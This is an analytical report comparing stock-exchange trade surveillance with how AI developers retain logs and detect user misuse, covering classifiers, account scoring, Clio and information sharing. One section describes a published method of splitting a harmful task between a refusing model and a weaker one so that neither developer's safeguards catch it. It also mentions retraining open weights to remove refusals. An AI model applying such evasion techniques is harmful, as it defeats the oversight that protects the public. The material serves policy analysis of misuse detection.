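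In 2023 the SEC approved a formula for funding the CAT that divides the charge for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down that approval in July 2025. According to a separate SEC order of March 16, 2026, also titled *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), the court faulted the agency for not explaining why exchanges could pass their third on to brokers and for leaving the CAT's actual costs out of its economic analysis. The court did not object to the three-way split itself.

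In the March 16 order, the SEC again approved much the same formula as a stopgap, and barred any further bills to brokers after March 31, 2028. The company that holds the CAT for the exchanges had warned that it might not survive without funding, which was a strong reason to approve something. But the brokers' trade association, SIFMA (2026), complained that the exchanges could still shift the entire cost. It said that brokers bear 80 per cent or more even under the equal split, because they also pay for FINRA. Brokers have no vote on the committee that runs the CAT, and FINRA has only one of the 28 votes, although it pays the largest share of the self-regulators' portion and does most of the surveillance.

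The March 27 order cut the time the CAT must keep data from six years under the original plan to three. The CAT can delete options dealers' quotes after six months. Together with smaller changes, these cuts should save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). In support of the three-year limit, the exchanges reported that only 750, or 2 per cent, of the 38,028 requests through one of the CAT's search tools between January and November 2025 concerned trades more than three years old.

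Deleting the dealers' quotes seems sensible, since they take up enormous space and regulators can get much of the related price data elsewhere. Deleting everything else after three years is harder to defend. The government generally has five years to bring a securities fraud case, and one search of old data may matter more than a hundred routine ones. SIFMA suggested moving old records to cheaper, slower storage, and the exchanges' own figures imply that deleting them saves only about $2 million a year more. The SEC acknowledged that its staff use older data. It said they could ask firms for the records or save copies in advance, though saving copies requires knowing which trades will matter later.

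On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It would repeal Rule 613 and have exchanges and brokers report much the same data directly to the agency or to a contractor it chooses. Congress would fund the system. Randall says the change is intended to cut operating costs by more than $100 million a year. He doesn't say what figure the savings are measured from, but the 2026 budget had already fallen to about $147 million by March.

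The main argument for the takeover is that the SEC effectively decides what the CAT collects, uses it more than anyone, and pays nothing, which SIFMA thinks gives the agency little reason to economise. FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel have also supported public funding, which could save them all money. On the other side, the CAT would depend on Congress's annual budget. *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in August that the agency would examine whether it had the resources to take over. The government would also directly run a database of almost everyone's stock trades. The American Securities Association still welcomed the plan, although a recent data lapse at the SEC had strengthened the case for collecting less. The public can comment until January 25, 2027.

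### Abuse split between exchanges

The CAT's main advantage over a single exchange's records is that it can reveal cheating spread across two exchanges. The spoofer who wanted $10.05 for her 1,000 shares could place her 50,000 fake buy orders on one exchange and sell her shares on another, because traders watch prices on all of them and the false demand raises the price everywhere. The first exchange's staff would see large orders that someone cancelled without selling anything, and the second's would see an ordinary sale, so neither would have enough for a case.

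Exchanges dealt with this problem long before the CAT. In the early 1980s, American exchanges formed the Intermarket Surveillance Group, which now has members around the world. When an inquiry at one exchange leads to another, the first can ask the second for its trading records. The SEC has also made such arrangements a condition of listing. For years it refused to let exchanges list funds that held bitcoin, largely because the exchanges had no agreement to share surveillance information with a large enough regulated bitcoin market. It approved the first of these funds in January 2024.

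Asking for records works only if someone already suspects misconduct, so exchanges also delegate the search for it. Under one kind of agreement, which the SEC must approve, one SRO takes legal responsibility for firms that also belong to another, and the SEC releases the other SRO from that responsibility. An exchange can instead hire FINRA, but the exchange remains responsible if FINRA does the work badly. According to SIFMA, FINRA now carries out most if not all of the exchanges' cross-market surveillance. This saves each exchange from building the same system, but nearly all of them will miss whatever FINRA fails to detect.

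Following activity across platforms also depends on trades being recorded. SIFMA warned that if regulators allow digital tokens representing shares to trade outside registered exchanges and brokers, those trades won't reach the CAT unless the SEC requires it. A manipulator could then carry out half of a scheme where nobody records the orders.

### What AI developers keep

An AI developer can record much of the same kind of information as an exchange. For each request, its servers can store the time, the account, the model, the prompt, the output and the result of any safety check. But no general American rule specifies which records a developer must keep or for how long, and developers have chosen quite different retention periods.

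Under policies in force in late 2025, OpenAI normally kept API prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, while Google kept those from its Gemini API for 55 days. Anthropic deleted most business customers' data within 30 days, but if its safety systems flagged a conversation, it could keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Companies often kept consumer chats longer. OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, and Anthropic began keeping consumer chats for up to five years if the user allowed it to train on them.

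Thirty days is very short compared with the five years that a futures exchange keeps records. A developer that discovers a new kind of fraud in June may have no records from April to search, even if hundreds of users were committing it then. Anthropic's approach of keeping flagged conversations longer is a reasonable compromise, but it fails for misuse that nobody knew how to flag at the time.

Keeping logs longer creates a privacy risk that exchanges mostly avoid. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. The order covered chats deleted by users who had no part in the dispute. It ended that September, but the court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The CAT's rules forbid private litigants to use its data. If lawmakers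 want AI developers to keep logs for years, they should probably consider a similar ban, since the logs may contain users' worst secrets.

Zero data retention is the other extreme, in which a developer agrees not to store a business customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. Hospitals, banks and law firms want this arrangement. OpenAI makes an exception for images that appear to show child sexual abuse. The developer can still run automated checks while it handles a request, and may keep the results, but it can't go back and read the conversation to find out whether a check missed something or wrongly accused someone. The customer may have its own log, but that helps only if the customer isn't the one misusing the model.

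When a cloud company resells a model, the developer may be unable to see how the model is used. Amazon has said in its documentation for Bedrock, the service through which it sells other companies' models, that it doesn't store prompts and outputs by default and that the models' makers can't see them. Microsoft has run its own abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and its staff have reviewed flagged material. Someone OpenAI has banned could therefore use an Azure customer's app, and OpenAI might have no record of that use.

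Even when requests reach the developer, it may not know whether a thousand of them came from one person or many. OpenAI and Anthropic let businesses attach a code for each end user, which need not reveal a name. This is the closest thing to the CAT's customer code, but it is generally optional, and each business makes up its own. A person who used a homework app and a travel app would have a different code in each, and a business that wanted to hide a user could assign that user a new code every day.

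AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering, leave a fuller record because they work by calling tools to search the web, open files, run commands or send emails. The model must receive the result of each step before choosing the next, so the developer's log can contain both the command and its result. In the vulnerability scan from the previous section, an investigator could see which machines the agent examined and whether it then broke into one.

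Records become harder to follow when an agent gives part of a job to other agents, perhaps from another company. Each developer then has records of only part of the work, with no shared routing number to link them as a broker's records are linked to an exchange's. To the website at the other end, the agent may look like an anonymous browser. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as remedies, and notes that all of these could threaten privacy and concentrate power. An identifier that shows which system acted, and lets an investigator ask its operator who the user was, would expose less than publishing the user's name with every action.

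### What developers tell one another

Splitting a harmful task between AI companies is at least as easy as splitting a trade between exchanges. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of harmful tasks to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but plainly harmful parts to a weaker model that does not. The pair succeeded much more often than either model alone. The capable model's developer would have found nothing objectionable in its log. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that some of the groups it had banned were using several companies' systems.

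AI developers have no equivalent of the CAT to combine records from different platforms. Their main channel for sharing information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses, such as a way of getting round a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and worrying capabilities, such as signs that a model could help with a biological weapon. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members were also sharing signs of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs.

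The Forum publishes little about what its members share, so outsiders can't tell how often a warning has led another company to find the same user. Sharing is also voluntary. Technology companies share more about individuals to fight child abuse. Through Lantern, a programme that began in 2023, they exchange details such as the usernames and email addresses of accounts that broke their rules on child sexual exploitation. Each company then investigates for itself. That seems the right model for sharing bans between AI platforms, because a match justifies an investigation but doesn't prove guilt.

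Antitrust law is one reason for caution, because competitors who agree not to serve someone may be organising an illegal boycott. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer, Harold Silver, and refused to tell him why or give him a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law, and that its power to regulate itself did not excuse an unfair procedure. AI companies lack the legal role that the exchange relied on in its defence. If they agreed to honour one another's bans automatically, a customer who lost access everywhere because of one company's mistake would have a good antitrust argument.

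The antitrust risk is lower if companies share facts but make decisions separately. In 2014 the American antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause problems, and a 2015 law explicitly protected such sharing. Congress let that law lapse in October 2025 and then revived it for short periods. The law was written for information such as malicious software and computer addresses, so it is not well suited to sharing a suspicious conversation about poison.

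Privacy law also limits what platforms can share. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services may voluntarily disclose the contents of users' messages, though courts have not settled how far it covers conversations with a chatbot. European law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and limits the data shared to what the purpose requires. Sending a competitor a whole conversation with the user's name may well cause problems under either law, but describing a new trick rarely does.

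AI developers could take a middle course modeled on the CAT's customer code. They would keep their own logs and share only a code for each person they had banned for serious misuse, together with the reason. They would need a reliable identifier to make the code from. Brokers have Social Security numbers, but most AI companies have little more than an email address. The outside identity service described earlier could solve this for vetted users, but matching will remain unreliable for everyone else. A central store of everyone's prompts would catch more misuse, but it would be a far more tempting target than the CAT.

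### Models with no central log

All these arrangements assume that a company handles the request. An open-weight model, such as one in Meta's Llama family, can run on the user's own machine because the user can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The prompts and answers then stay on that machine, so the developer receives nothing it could log. The developer might know how many times the file has been downloaded, but it can tell little from that about how people use the model. It also can't close a user's account or recall the copies.

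A developer could build a reporting function into the software it supplies with the model, but users can run the weights with other software and can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests. A duty to keep logs would bind companies that offer open-weight models as an online service, which is how many people use them because large models need expensive machines. Those companies have accounts, payment details and prompts, as developers of closed models do. Businesses that only rent out computers know who is paying but often don't know which model is running.

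Open-weight models create the same gap in the records that SIFMA fears from shares trading outside the CAT. Regulators can order a trading platform to report, but they can't realistically order every owner of a powerful computer to do so. Open weights also have advantages, since a hospital can use such a model without sending patients' records to anyone. But they limit what better logs at the big developers can achieve. Stricter and more thorough logs give a careful criminal more reason to do the incriminating part of the work on his own computer, provided that a model he can download is good enough for it.

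## How exchanges detect spoofing, wash trading and insider trading

Exchanges use software to search their order and trade records for signs of abuse, a practice called trade surveillance. When activity matches a known pattern, the software raises an alert and a staff member reviews it. Many alerts are false positives, meaning that the trader did nothing wrong. The difficulty is catching spoofers without also flagging honest traders. Flagging every cancelled order, for example, would catch every spoofer but also every honest trader who cancelled an order.

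### Spoofing

Suppose a trader offers to sell 10 wheat contracts slightly above the market price. Over the next 0.3 seconds she enters five orders to buy 100 contracts each. Other traders see the demand, and the price rises. Someone buys her 10 contracts 0.6 seconds after she offered them, and 0.05 seconds later she cancels all five buy orders.

Her buy orders totalled 50 times the size of her sell order. She cancelled 500 of the 510 contracts she ordered, or 98 per cent, and the cancelled orders stood for about 0.45 seconds on average.

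The share of orders a trader cancels is nearly useless on its own as evidence of spoofing. Coscia argued in his appeal that high-frequency traders, who trade by computer in fractions of a second, cancel 98 per cent of their orders. Many of them are market makers, firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell and earn the small gap between the two prices. A market maker has to replace its orders whenever the price moves, or someone will trade against an outdated one. If it always keeps an order for 10 contracts on each side, replaces both 50 times in a minute, and trades on one buy order and one sell order, it cancels about 98 per cent of its orders.

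| | Spoofer | Market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts ordered | 510 | 1,000 |
| Share cancelled | 98% | 98% |
| Share cancelled, buying side | 100% | 98% |
| Share cancelled, selling side | 0% | 98% |
| Size of one side against the other | 50 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Average order as a percentage of average trade | 850% | 100% |
| Average life of an order | about 0.5 seconds | about 1.2 seconds |

The market maker treats both sides alike, while the spoofer cancels everything on one side and nothing on the other. Order lifetime is a weaker clue, because a faster market maker could cancel sooner than the spoofer. The timing of the cancellation relative to the trader's own small trade is more useful. But a market maker who has just sold 10 contracts may also withdraw her other orders, because the buyer might know something she doesn't. One episode therefore proves little, so a basic spoofing search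 starts from each small trade, checks whether the same trader had much larger orders on the opposite side and then cancelled them, and counts how often this happens.

The Seventh Circuit's appeal opinion in *United States v. Coscia* (2017) gives the same kinds of measurements for a real spoofer. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of Coscia's small orders traded, against 0.08 per cent of his large ones, so a small order was about 445 times as likely to trade. The gap was also wide, though smaller, on the Intercontinental Exchange, the second exchange in the case. Its compliance director testified that people normally place orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate.

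Coscia's average order was about 16 times as large as his average trade, which gave him an order-to-trade ratio of 1,592 per cent. Other traders' ratios ranged from 91 to 264 per cent. Only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of those from other high-frequency traders. Over two months he made 96 per cent of all cancellations in Brent oil futures on the Intercontinental Exchange.

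Almost any search would have picked him out. A more careful spoofer would vary the sizes, leave the orders up longer, and stop after a few rounds. She could also place the large orders in a related product or through a friend's account. Brokerage firms' surveillance is still weak here. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), FINRA's latest annual report on the industry criticised firms for checking too little across products and customers.

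### Wash trading

The simplest way to detect wash trades is to look for trades with the same beneficial owner on both sides, meaning the person who gets the profits, whatever name is on the account. An exchange or broker can compare tax numbers, addresses, bank accounts and the devices people log in from. Many exchanges also block trades between accounts they know have the same owner. Wash traders can try to evade these checks by opening accounts under other names.

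An exchange that doesn't know who owns the accounts can look for wash trading by finding positions that cancel out. Suppose Ann sells 1,000 shares to Ben, Ben sells them to Cat, and Cat sells them back to Ann, all at $10 within a minute. The exchange reports 3,000 shares traded, but everyone holds what they held before. Software can represent each trader as a point and each sale as an arrow, search for closed loops like this one, and check whether everyone in them ends up with roughly the position they started with. But if a stranger buys the shares from Ben before Cat does, the loop never closes and the search misses the scheme.

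A method from Columbia University avoids this problem. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) applies it to Polymarket, where people trade shares that each pay a dollar if some event happens and nothing otherwise. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see which accounts, called wallets, traded with each other, but not who owns them. The researchers reasoned that wash traders keep closing their positions, as many honest traders do, but trade almost entirely with other accounts that behave the same way.

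Each wallet starts with a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once. A position counts as closed once the wallet has shed at least 99.5 per cent of its peak holding. The software then recalculates every score as half the wallet's starting score plus half the average score of its trading partners, weighted by volume. It repeats this until the scores settle, which took 12 rounds. Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other stay at 1. An honest day trader who always closes her positions also starts at 1, but if her partners average 0.3, her score drops to 0.65.

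The software flags a trade when both wallets score above a cut-off. It picks a cut-off between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market, so that the suspected wallets trade as little as possible with other wallets. If more than 10 per cent of their trading involves other wallets at every cut-off, it flags nothing in that market.

In one of the markets, traders bet on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by between 1.0 and 1.5 per cent. Two wallets named MAY175 and MAY176 traded the same 7,291 shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour, until another trader's order interrupted them. Together with a third wallet, they accounted for 56.8 per cent of the shares traded in that market. They belonged to a group of 200 wallets that traded over 116 million shares and lost a combined $57.86.

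Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time and did not check identities, so wash trading cost almost nothing. It might also have been profitable, because crypto companies sometimes reward early users with free tokens, and many people expected Polymarket to give them out in proportion to how much each user had traded.

From November 2022 to October 2025 the method flagged 24.2 per cent of all shares traded, with a weekly peak near 60 per cent in December 2024. These are percentages of shares, not dollars, so they don't measure how much money changed hands falsely. The difference can be large when shares cost as little as a tenth of a cent. In a market on a Romanian presidential candidate, people traded 326.5 million shares worth only $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5 per cent of those shares.

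The researchers had no list of proven wash trades to check against, and Fortune (2025) reported that they presented their numbers as estimates. But they traced direct payments between wallets, which suggest a common owner. One network of 1,028 linked wallets had traded 792 million shares, and the new method flagged 99.9 per cent of the trading inside it. It flagged only 8.7 per cent of the trading within a group of 890 wallets that traded in triangles, whereas an older loop search caught 72.2 per cent. Across all of Polymarket, though, the loop search found only about a quarter of what the new method flagged, so an exchange would benefit from running both.

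The new method also found no wash trading in Polymarket's three largest markets, all about Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The crypto research firm Chaos Labs had earlier concluded that about a third of trading in the presidential market was probably wash trading. Chaos Labs may have been wrong, or the wash traders may have dealt with too many strangers for the method to separate them from ordinary traders.

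Most crypto exchanges don't publish who traded with whom. For *Crypto Wash Trading* (2023), Cong, Li and colleagues had only the size, price and time of about 448 million trades on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. They used three tests to look for signs that a computer had made the trades up. The first was whether trade sizes followed Benford's law, under which about 30 per cent of the numbers in many natural collections begin with the digit 1. The second was whether trades bunched at round sizes such as 0.5 bitcoin, as real trades do because people like round numbers. The third was whether very large trades became rarer with size at the rate seen in other financial markets.

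The three exchanges licensed by New York State passed the first-digit and round-number tests for every currency examined. Of the 16 smaller unregulated exchanges, half violated Benford's law, the basis of the first-digit test, in at least one currency, and half showed no bunching at round numbers.

To estimate wash trading, Cong and colleagues compared round and unrounded trades. If regulated exchanges have two units of unrounded trading for every unit of round trading, and an unregulated exchange has ten, they would count two of the ten as real and eight as fake. The estimate would then be 8 of the 11 units traded, or 73 per cent. Their average estimate for the unregulated exchanges was 77.5 per cent.

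That figure depends on assuming that honest customers everywhere round their trades about as often as customers of the three licensed exchanges. An exchange popular with people who trade by computer would look worse than it is. Cong and colleagues adjusted for differences they could observe, and the estimate for the smaller exchanges stayed above 70 per cent. I put less weight on the exact percentage than on the odd patterns, which are hard to explain innocently. The study also found that wash trading equal to 70 per cent of reported volume moved an exchange up 46 places in a popular ranking. Exchanges therefore had a motive to fake trades themselves, a problem that no in-house surveillance team will solve.

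### Insider trading

To detect insider trading, surveillance staff usually start with an announcement that moved a share price and check who bought or sold just before it.

*Exchange Trading Rules, Surveillance and Insider Trading* (Aitken, Cumming and Zhan, 2013) describes how SMARTS, a surveillance company, looks for suspected insider trading. SMARTS first checks whether the share price moved unusually around the time of a news announcement. It estimates how the share would have moved if it had simply followed the market, and adds up the differences between the actual and estimated movements from six days before the news to two days after. It then compares the total with the share's behaviour over an earlier 250-day period, and treats the case as suspicious if the total is more than three standard deviations from normal. (A standard deviation measures how widely a number usually varies.)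 For example, if a share's nine-day movements against the market have a standard deviation of 4 per cent, the threshold is 12 per cent. Staff then try to remove cases where investors could have guessed the news from public information.

The next step is to score the individual accounts. Suppose a company's shares trade at $20 on Tuesday and rise to $27.50 after a takeover announcement on Thursday. A pension fund that bought 200,000 shares on Tuesday has gained $1.5 million, and a man who bought 4,000 has gained $30,000. But the fund buys these shares every month, while the man had never owned them and spent $80,000 when he normally spends about $5,000 at a time. Ranking the accounts by profit alone would put the fund first even though the man's purchase was more unusual, so a sensible score uses both measures.

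A high score doesn't show that the trader knew about the deal, so FINRA asks the company who knew and when they learned of it, and asks brokers who owns the suspicious accounts. It can then send the traders' names to the company's insiders and ask whether they recognise anyone. Investigators also look for a shared address, employer or university. If the trader was the college roommate of a lawyer on the deal, they have a reason to look at phone records, though FINRA generally has to leave that to the SEC or prosecutors.

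FINRA can search more widely than a single exchange. Sam Draddy, who runs its market abuse unit, said on a FINRA podcast that his teams watch the whole American market in shares, options and bonds. But an insider who buys a small amount of a heavily traded stock may not stand out in anyone's data, and a friendship may leave no record.

### Choosing the cut-offs

An exchange might flag a trader who, ten times in a day, places a large order at least 20 times the size of her small ones and cancels it within two seconds. Surveillance staff can choose these thresholds by running the search on old records, where it should find known spoofers. If it also flags hundreds of innocent market makers, the staff tighten the thresholds, then examine a sample of activity that falls just short of them to see what they have missed. The thresholds have to differ between products because an order for 500 contracts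 could overwhelm the lumber market but go almost unnoticed in S&P 500 futures.

No setting avoids both kinds of error, and the choice can change the result a lot. Sirolly and colleagues would have flagged 18 per cent of trading on Polymarket with a fixed cut-off of 0.99 for every market, and 29.2 per cent with a cut-off of 0.9. They chose some of their settings partly because the results matched clusters that looked obviously abnormal on a diagram. This is a reasonable way to start when there are no confirmed cases, but it favours wash trading that is easy to see.

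Exchanges keep their cut-offs secret, just as CME Group won't say how long an order must stand to be safe. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to notice a badly chosen cut-off. FINRA can inspect brokerage firms' settings, and McGuireWoods lists poorly tuned alerts among the faults FINRA found.

### Machine learning

Instead of picking every cut-off by hand, staff can give machine-learning software past examples of abuse and of innocent trading, and it learns which combinations of measurements separate the two. It might learn, for example, that a 15-to-1 size ratio is suspicious when the cancellations follow the trader's own sales, but harmless when they follow a move in the price.

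FINRA was using such software by 2018 to find "mini-manipulation", in which someone briefly moves a share price to profit from options on that share. A FINRA official said the alerts were improving as staff trained the program (Markets Media, *Finra Taps AI to Stop 'Mini Manipulation'*, 2018). By January 2022, FINRA had moved most of its surveillance for market manipulation to deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses large neural networks (FINRA, 2022). These networks can find patterns in long sequences of orders without someone first deciding what to measure. Today FINRA runs many AI algorithms over the hundreds of billions of market events it receives each day, and its staff then investigate what the algorithms find.

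Nasdaq began using deep learning to watch its American stock market in 2019. It also sells surveillance software to other exchanges and regulators, a business it expanded in 2010 by buying SMARTS, a surveillance software company. The SEC has described its methods in less detail, but its Market Abuse Unit has a tool called ARTEMIS that searches years of trading records for people who repeatedly make well-timed trades just before news. This can expose someone whose individual trades are too small to attract attention, although among millions of traders a few will have long winning streaks by luck.

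These bodies rarely publish how many of their alerts prove correct, or how much abuse they later discover that the software missed. Machine learning probably helps, given how much data they have to search, but outsiders can't easily tell how much it helps.

### Does surveillance reduce abuse?

The broadest evidence comes from Aitken and colleagues, who compared 22 stock exchanges in 17 countries from 2003 to mid-2011. They counted suspected insider trading cases using the SMARTS method. They measured surveillance by how many kinds of manipulation each exchange monitored, within its own market and across markets, and rules by how many specific practices each rulebook covered.

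An increase of one standard deviation in surveillance was associated with 67 per cent fewer suspected cases but 26.3 per cent more profit per case. The same increase in the detail of rules was associated with 23.43 per cent fewer cases and 53.17 per cent more profit per case. Aitken and colleagues attribute the higher profits to deterrence, because people who fear getting caught break the law only when the reward is large. Multiplying the effects on cases and profit per case implies that broader surveillance would cut total suspected insider profits by about 58 per cent, while more detailed rules would raise them by about 17 per cent. This method is crude, since the two effects were estimated separately, but it suggests that counting cases alone can be misleading.

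Exchanges with good surveillance may differ from others in many other ways, so the researchers also used a change in European law. New rules took effect across the European Union in November 2007, and no single country had adopted them in response to its own scandals. After allowing for other factors, the researchers estimated that the change reduced cases by about a quarter of the overall average.

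The raw figures are less convincing. Suspected cases per million trades fell from 2.62 to 1.46 on the European exchanges under the new rules and from 4.39 to 2.98 elsewhere. The European fall was larger in percentage terms but smaller in absolute terms. The financial crisis began at about the same time. A share's normal variation grows in turbulent markets, so the effect of the same leak is less likely to exceed three standard deviations. The analysis allowed for differences between years, but the crisis didn't hit every country equally.

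The measurements have problems too. A suspected case is an unusual price movement around news, and nobody proved that an insider caused it. If insiders respond to better surveillance by making their trades harder to detect, suspected cases will fall even though insider trading hasn't. The profit figure multiplies all trading before the news by the unusual price rise, so it includes gains by people who were just lucky. The surveillance score came from a confidential survey of exchanges, and an exchange that checks badly for twenty abuses would score higher than one that checks well for ten. SMARTS and the research centre that worked with it on the data also had commercial interests in surveillance.

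The journal version, *Exchange trading rules, surveillance and suspected insider trading* (Aitken, Cumming and Zhan, 2015), kept the main conclusion and added "suspected" to the title. I find it plausible that surveillance deters some insiders, particularly those with little to gain, but the study is much weaker evidence for the size of the effect.

Polymarket is a smaller example of the same difficulty. Flagged trading there fell below 5 per cent of volume in mid-2025, then returned to about 20 per cent in early October. Sirolly and colleagues could not tell whether it fell because Polymarket had cracked down or because wash traders had learned to avoid detection. One wallet had already traded 6.7 million shares in a few hours while always keeping at least 3,000, then sold its remaining shares to other traders over nine days. The researchers' method flagged none of its trades.

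### What makes these methods work

A trader can do little more than enter, change and cancel orders, and a manipulative scheme limits how much she can vary them. A spoofer must place false orders large enough to mislead people, then cancel most of them before they are filled. A wash trader must avoid taking a real position. By contrast, someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime can reword the request, invent a reason for it, or spread it over a week of conversations.

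An exchange can also use prices to quantify harm and decide which alerts to review first. According to the Seventh Circuit opinion, one trading firm lost $480 to Coscia in 400 milliseconds, and another estimated its losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The total loss could not be calculated because he had made thousands of anonymous trades with countless people, so the sentencing judge used his $1.4 million gain instead.

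Finally, exchanges have some confirmed cases to learn from. A new spoofing search that misses Coscia's orders is inadequate. Leaked records from Mt. Gox, a defunct bitcoin exchange, gave researchers a similar check for wash trading because they included trades with the same account on both sides. Cong and colleagues say a later study of those records supported their statistical tests. But confirmed cases mostly involve schemes that somebody already knew how to find or that an insider reported. Software trained on them may get very good at catching spoofing like Coscia's and still miss a kind of manipulation that no one has prosecuted.

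## How AI developers detect misuse by their users

Unlike exchange software, which can measure an order, an AI developer's software has to interpret text. Developers therefore combine several kinds of check, from programs that score a single question and its answer to people who investigate a whole network of users. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee in April that the leading American companies' monitoring had met with "mixed success" but was improving.

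### Classifiers on single exchanges

A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories, such as requests for help with a weapon and everything else. It scores the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. If the score passes a cut-off, the system can block the answer or raise an alert. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI also uses blocklists, models that reason about a text before judging it, and hash-matching. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it makes few mistakes but can't recognise new material.

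Classifiers work best when the text of a request is nearly enough to identify misuse. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, also describes two researchers who used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins. The classifier let most of their work through by design, because it targets known biological weapons and this research could lead to either a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concluded that in such fields a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm, since the text doesn't reliably show what the user intends.

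Sometimes no single request looks suspicious. A man who described himself as a procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude for supplier lists, tender documents and requests for price quotes. Any office might need these, but together they amounted to an effort to get round European trade controls.

### Scoring an account over time

A developer can catch more misuse by combining evidence about an account. OpenAI gives the example of a message that seems harmless until a reviewer sees the pattern across several conversations.

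Adding up evidence also protects honest users from a single bad score. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand, and each honest user sends 1,000 messages a year. If the errors fall at random, about 63 per cent of these users would get at least one flag during the year (1 − 0.999^1,000), so a single flag is very weak evidence of misuse. Five flags of the same kind in a week are stronger evidence, although an honest user such as a crime novelist could get those too.

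Reading an account's long history takes time, so Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. A reviewer can then read a page about an account instead of hundreds of conversations. Anthropic described using it in 2025, together with classifiers, to find and ban accounts.

This layer is weak because accounts don't always correspond to individual users. One account in the September report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and a single score would have combined them. In another case, a small Russian team building armed drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. New accounts also have no history to score, and a customer with zero data retention leaves no conversations to summarise.

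### Grouping similar conversations

In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that shows what people use Claude for without staff reading their conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, describes the main steps. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and drops any group with too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users. A model summarises each remaining group, and another check rates the summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. The original system also arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

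If 600 accounts each asked for twenty hotel reviews in the voices of different guests, a classifier trained to detect requests about weapons would not flag them. Anthropic's Clio could show staff the requests as one large group, even if nobody had thought to look for invented reviews. When it released Clio, Anthropic said the system had helped it find a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Exchanges also need methods that don't depend on past cases.

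Clio's privacy protections also hide rare misuse, because three people planning an attack will never form a group of 50. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that a summary can also reveal sensitive information about a community without identifying anyone in it. Anthropic has not announced a replacement for Clio. In 2025 Google researchers proposed a similar system, Urania, with a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

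### Links between accounts

Developers also look for accounts that appear to belong to different people but are controlled by one organisation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a set of accounts that showed identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. It gives an example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a prompt is ordinary unless it arrives in tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow ability.

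Accounts can be linked for innocent reasons. Thousands of students may share a university's internet address, and a family may share a credit card. Rare links should therefore count for more than common ones. A developer can't see links to accounts at other companies unless those companies share information.

### Human investigators

The final layer is a team of human investigators. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's team gets leads from detection software, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. The investigators work out what a user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is.

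People can use facts that the software wasn't designed to detect. In the chikungunya case, the classifier had already blocked the request, but staff noticed that the supposedly civilian research was due to take place at a military institute. They investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

Investigators can examine only a tiny fraction of users, so the earlier layers largely decide whose conversations they read.

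### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a developer has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious harm. Its detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Even a detector this accurate would produce about 100,000 false alerts and 950 correct ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be correct. Most alerts would be false because there are about 100,000 innocent users for every user planning serious harm.

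Suppose that, in a second stage, reviewers read the flagged conversations and keep 90 per cent of the real cases and 2 per cent of the false ones.

| | People planning harm | Innocent people | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | |
| After the detector | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | 855 | about 2,000 | 30% |

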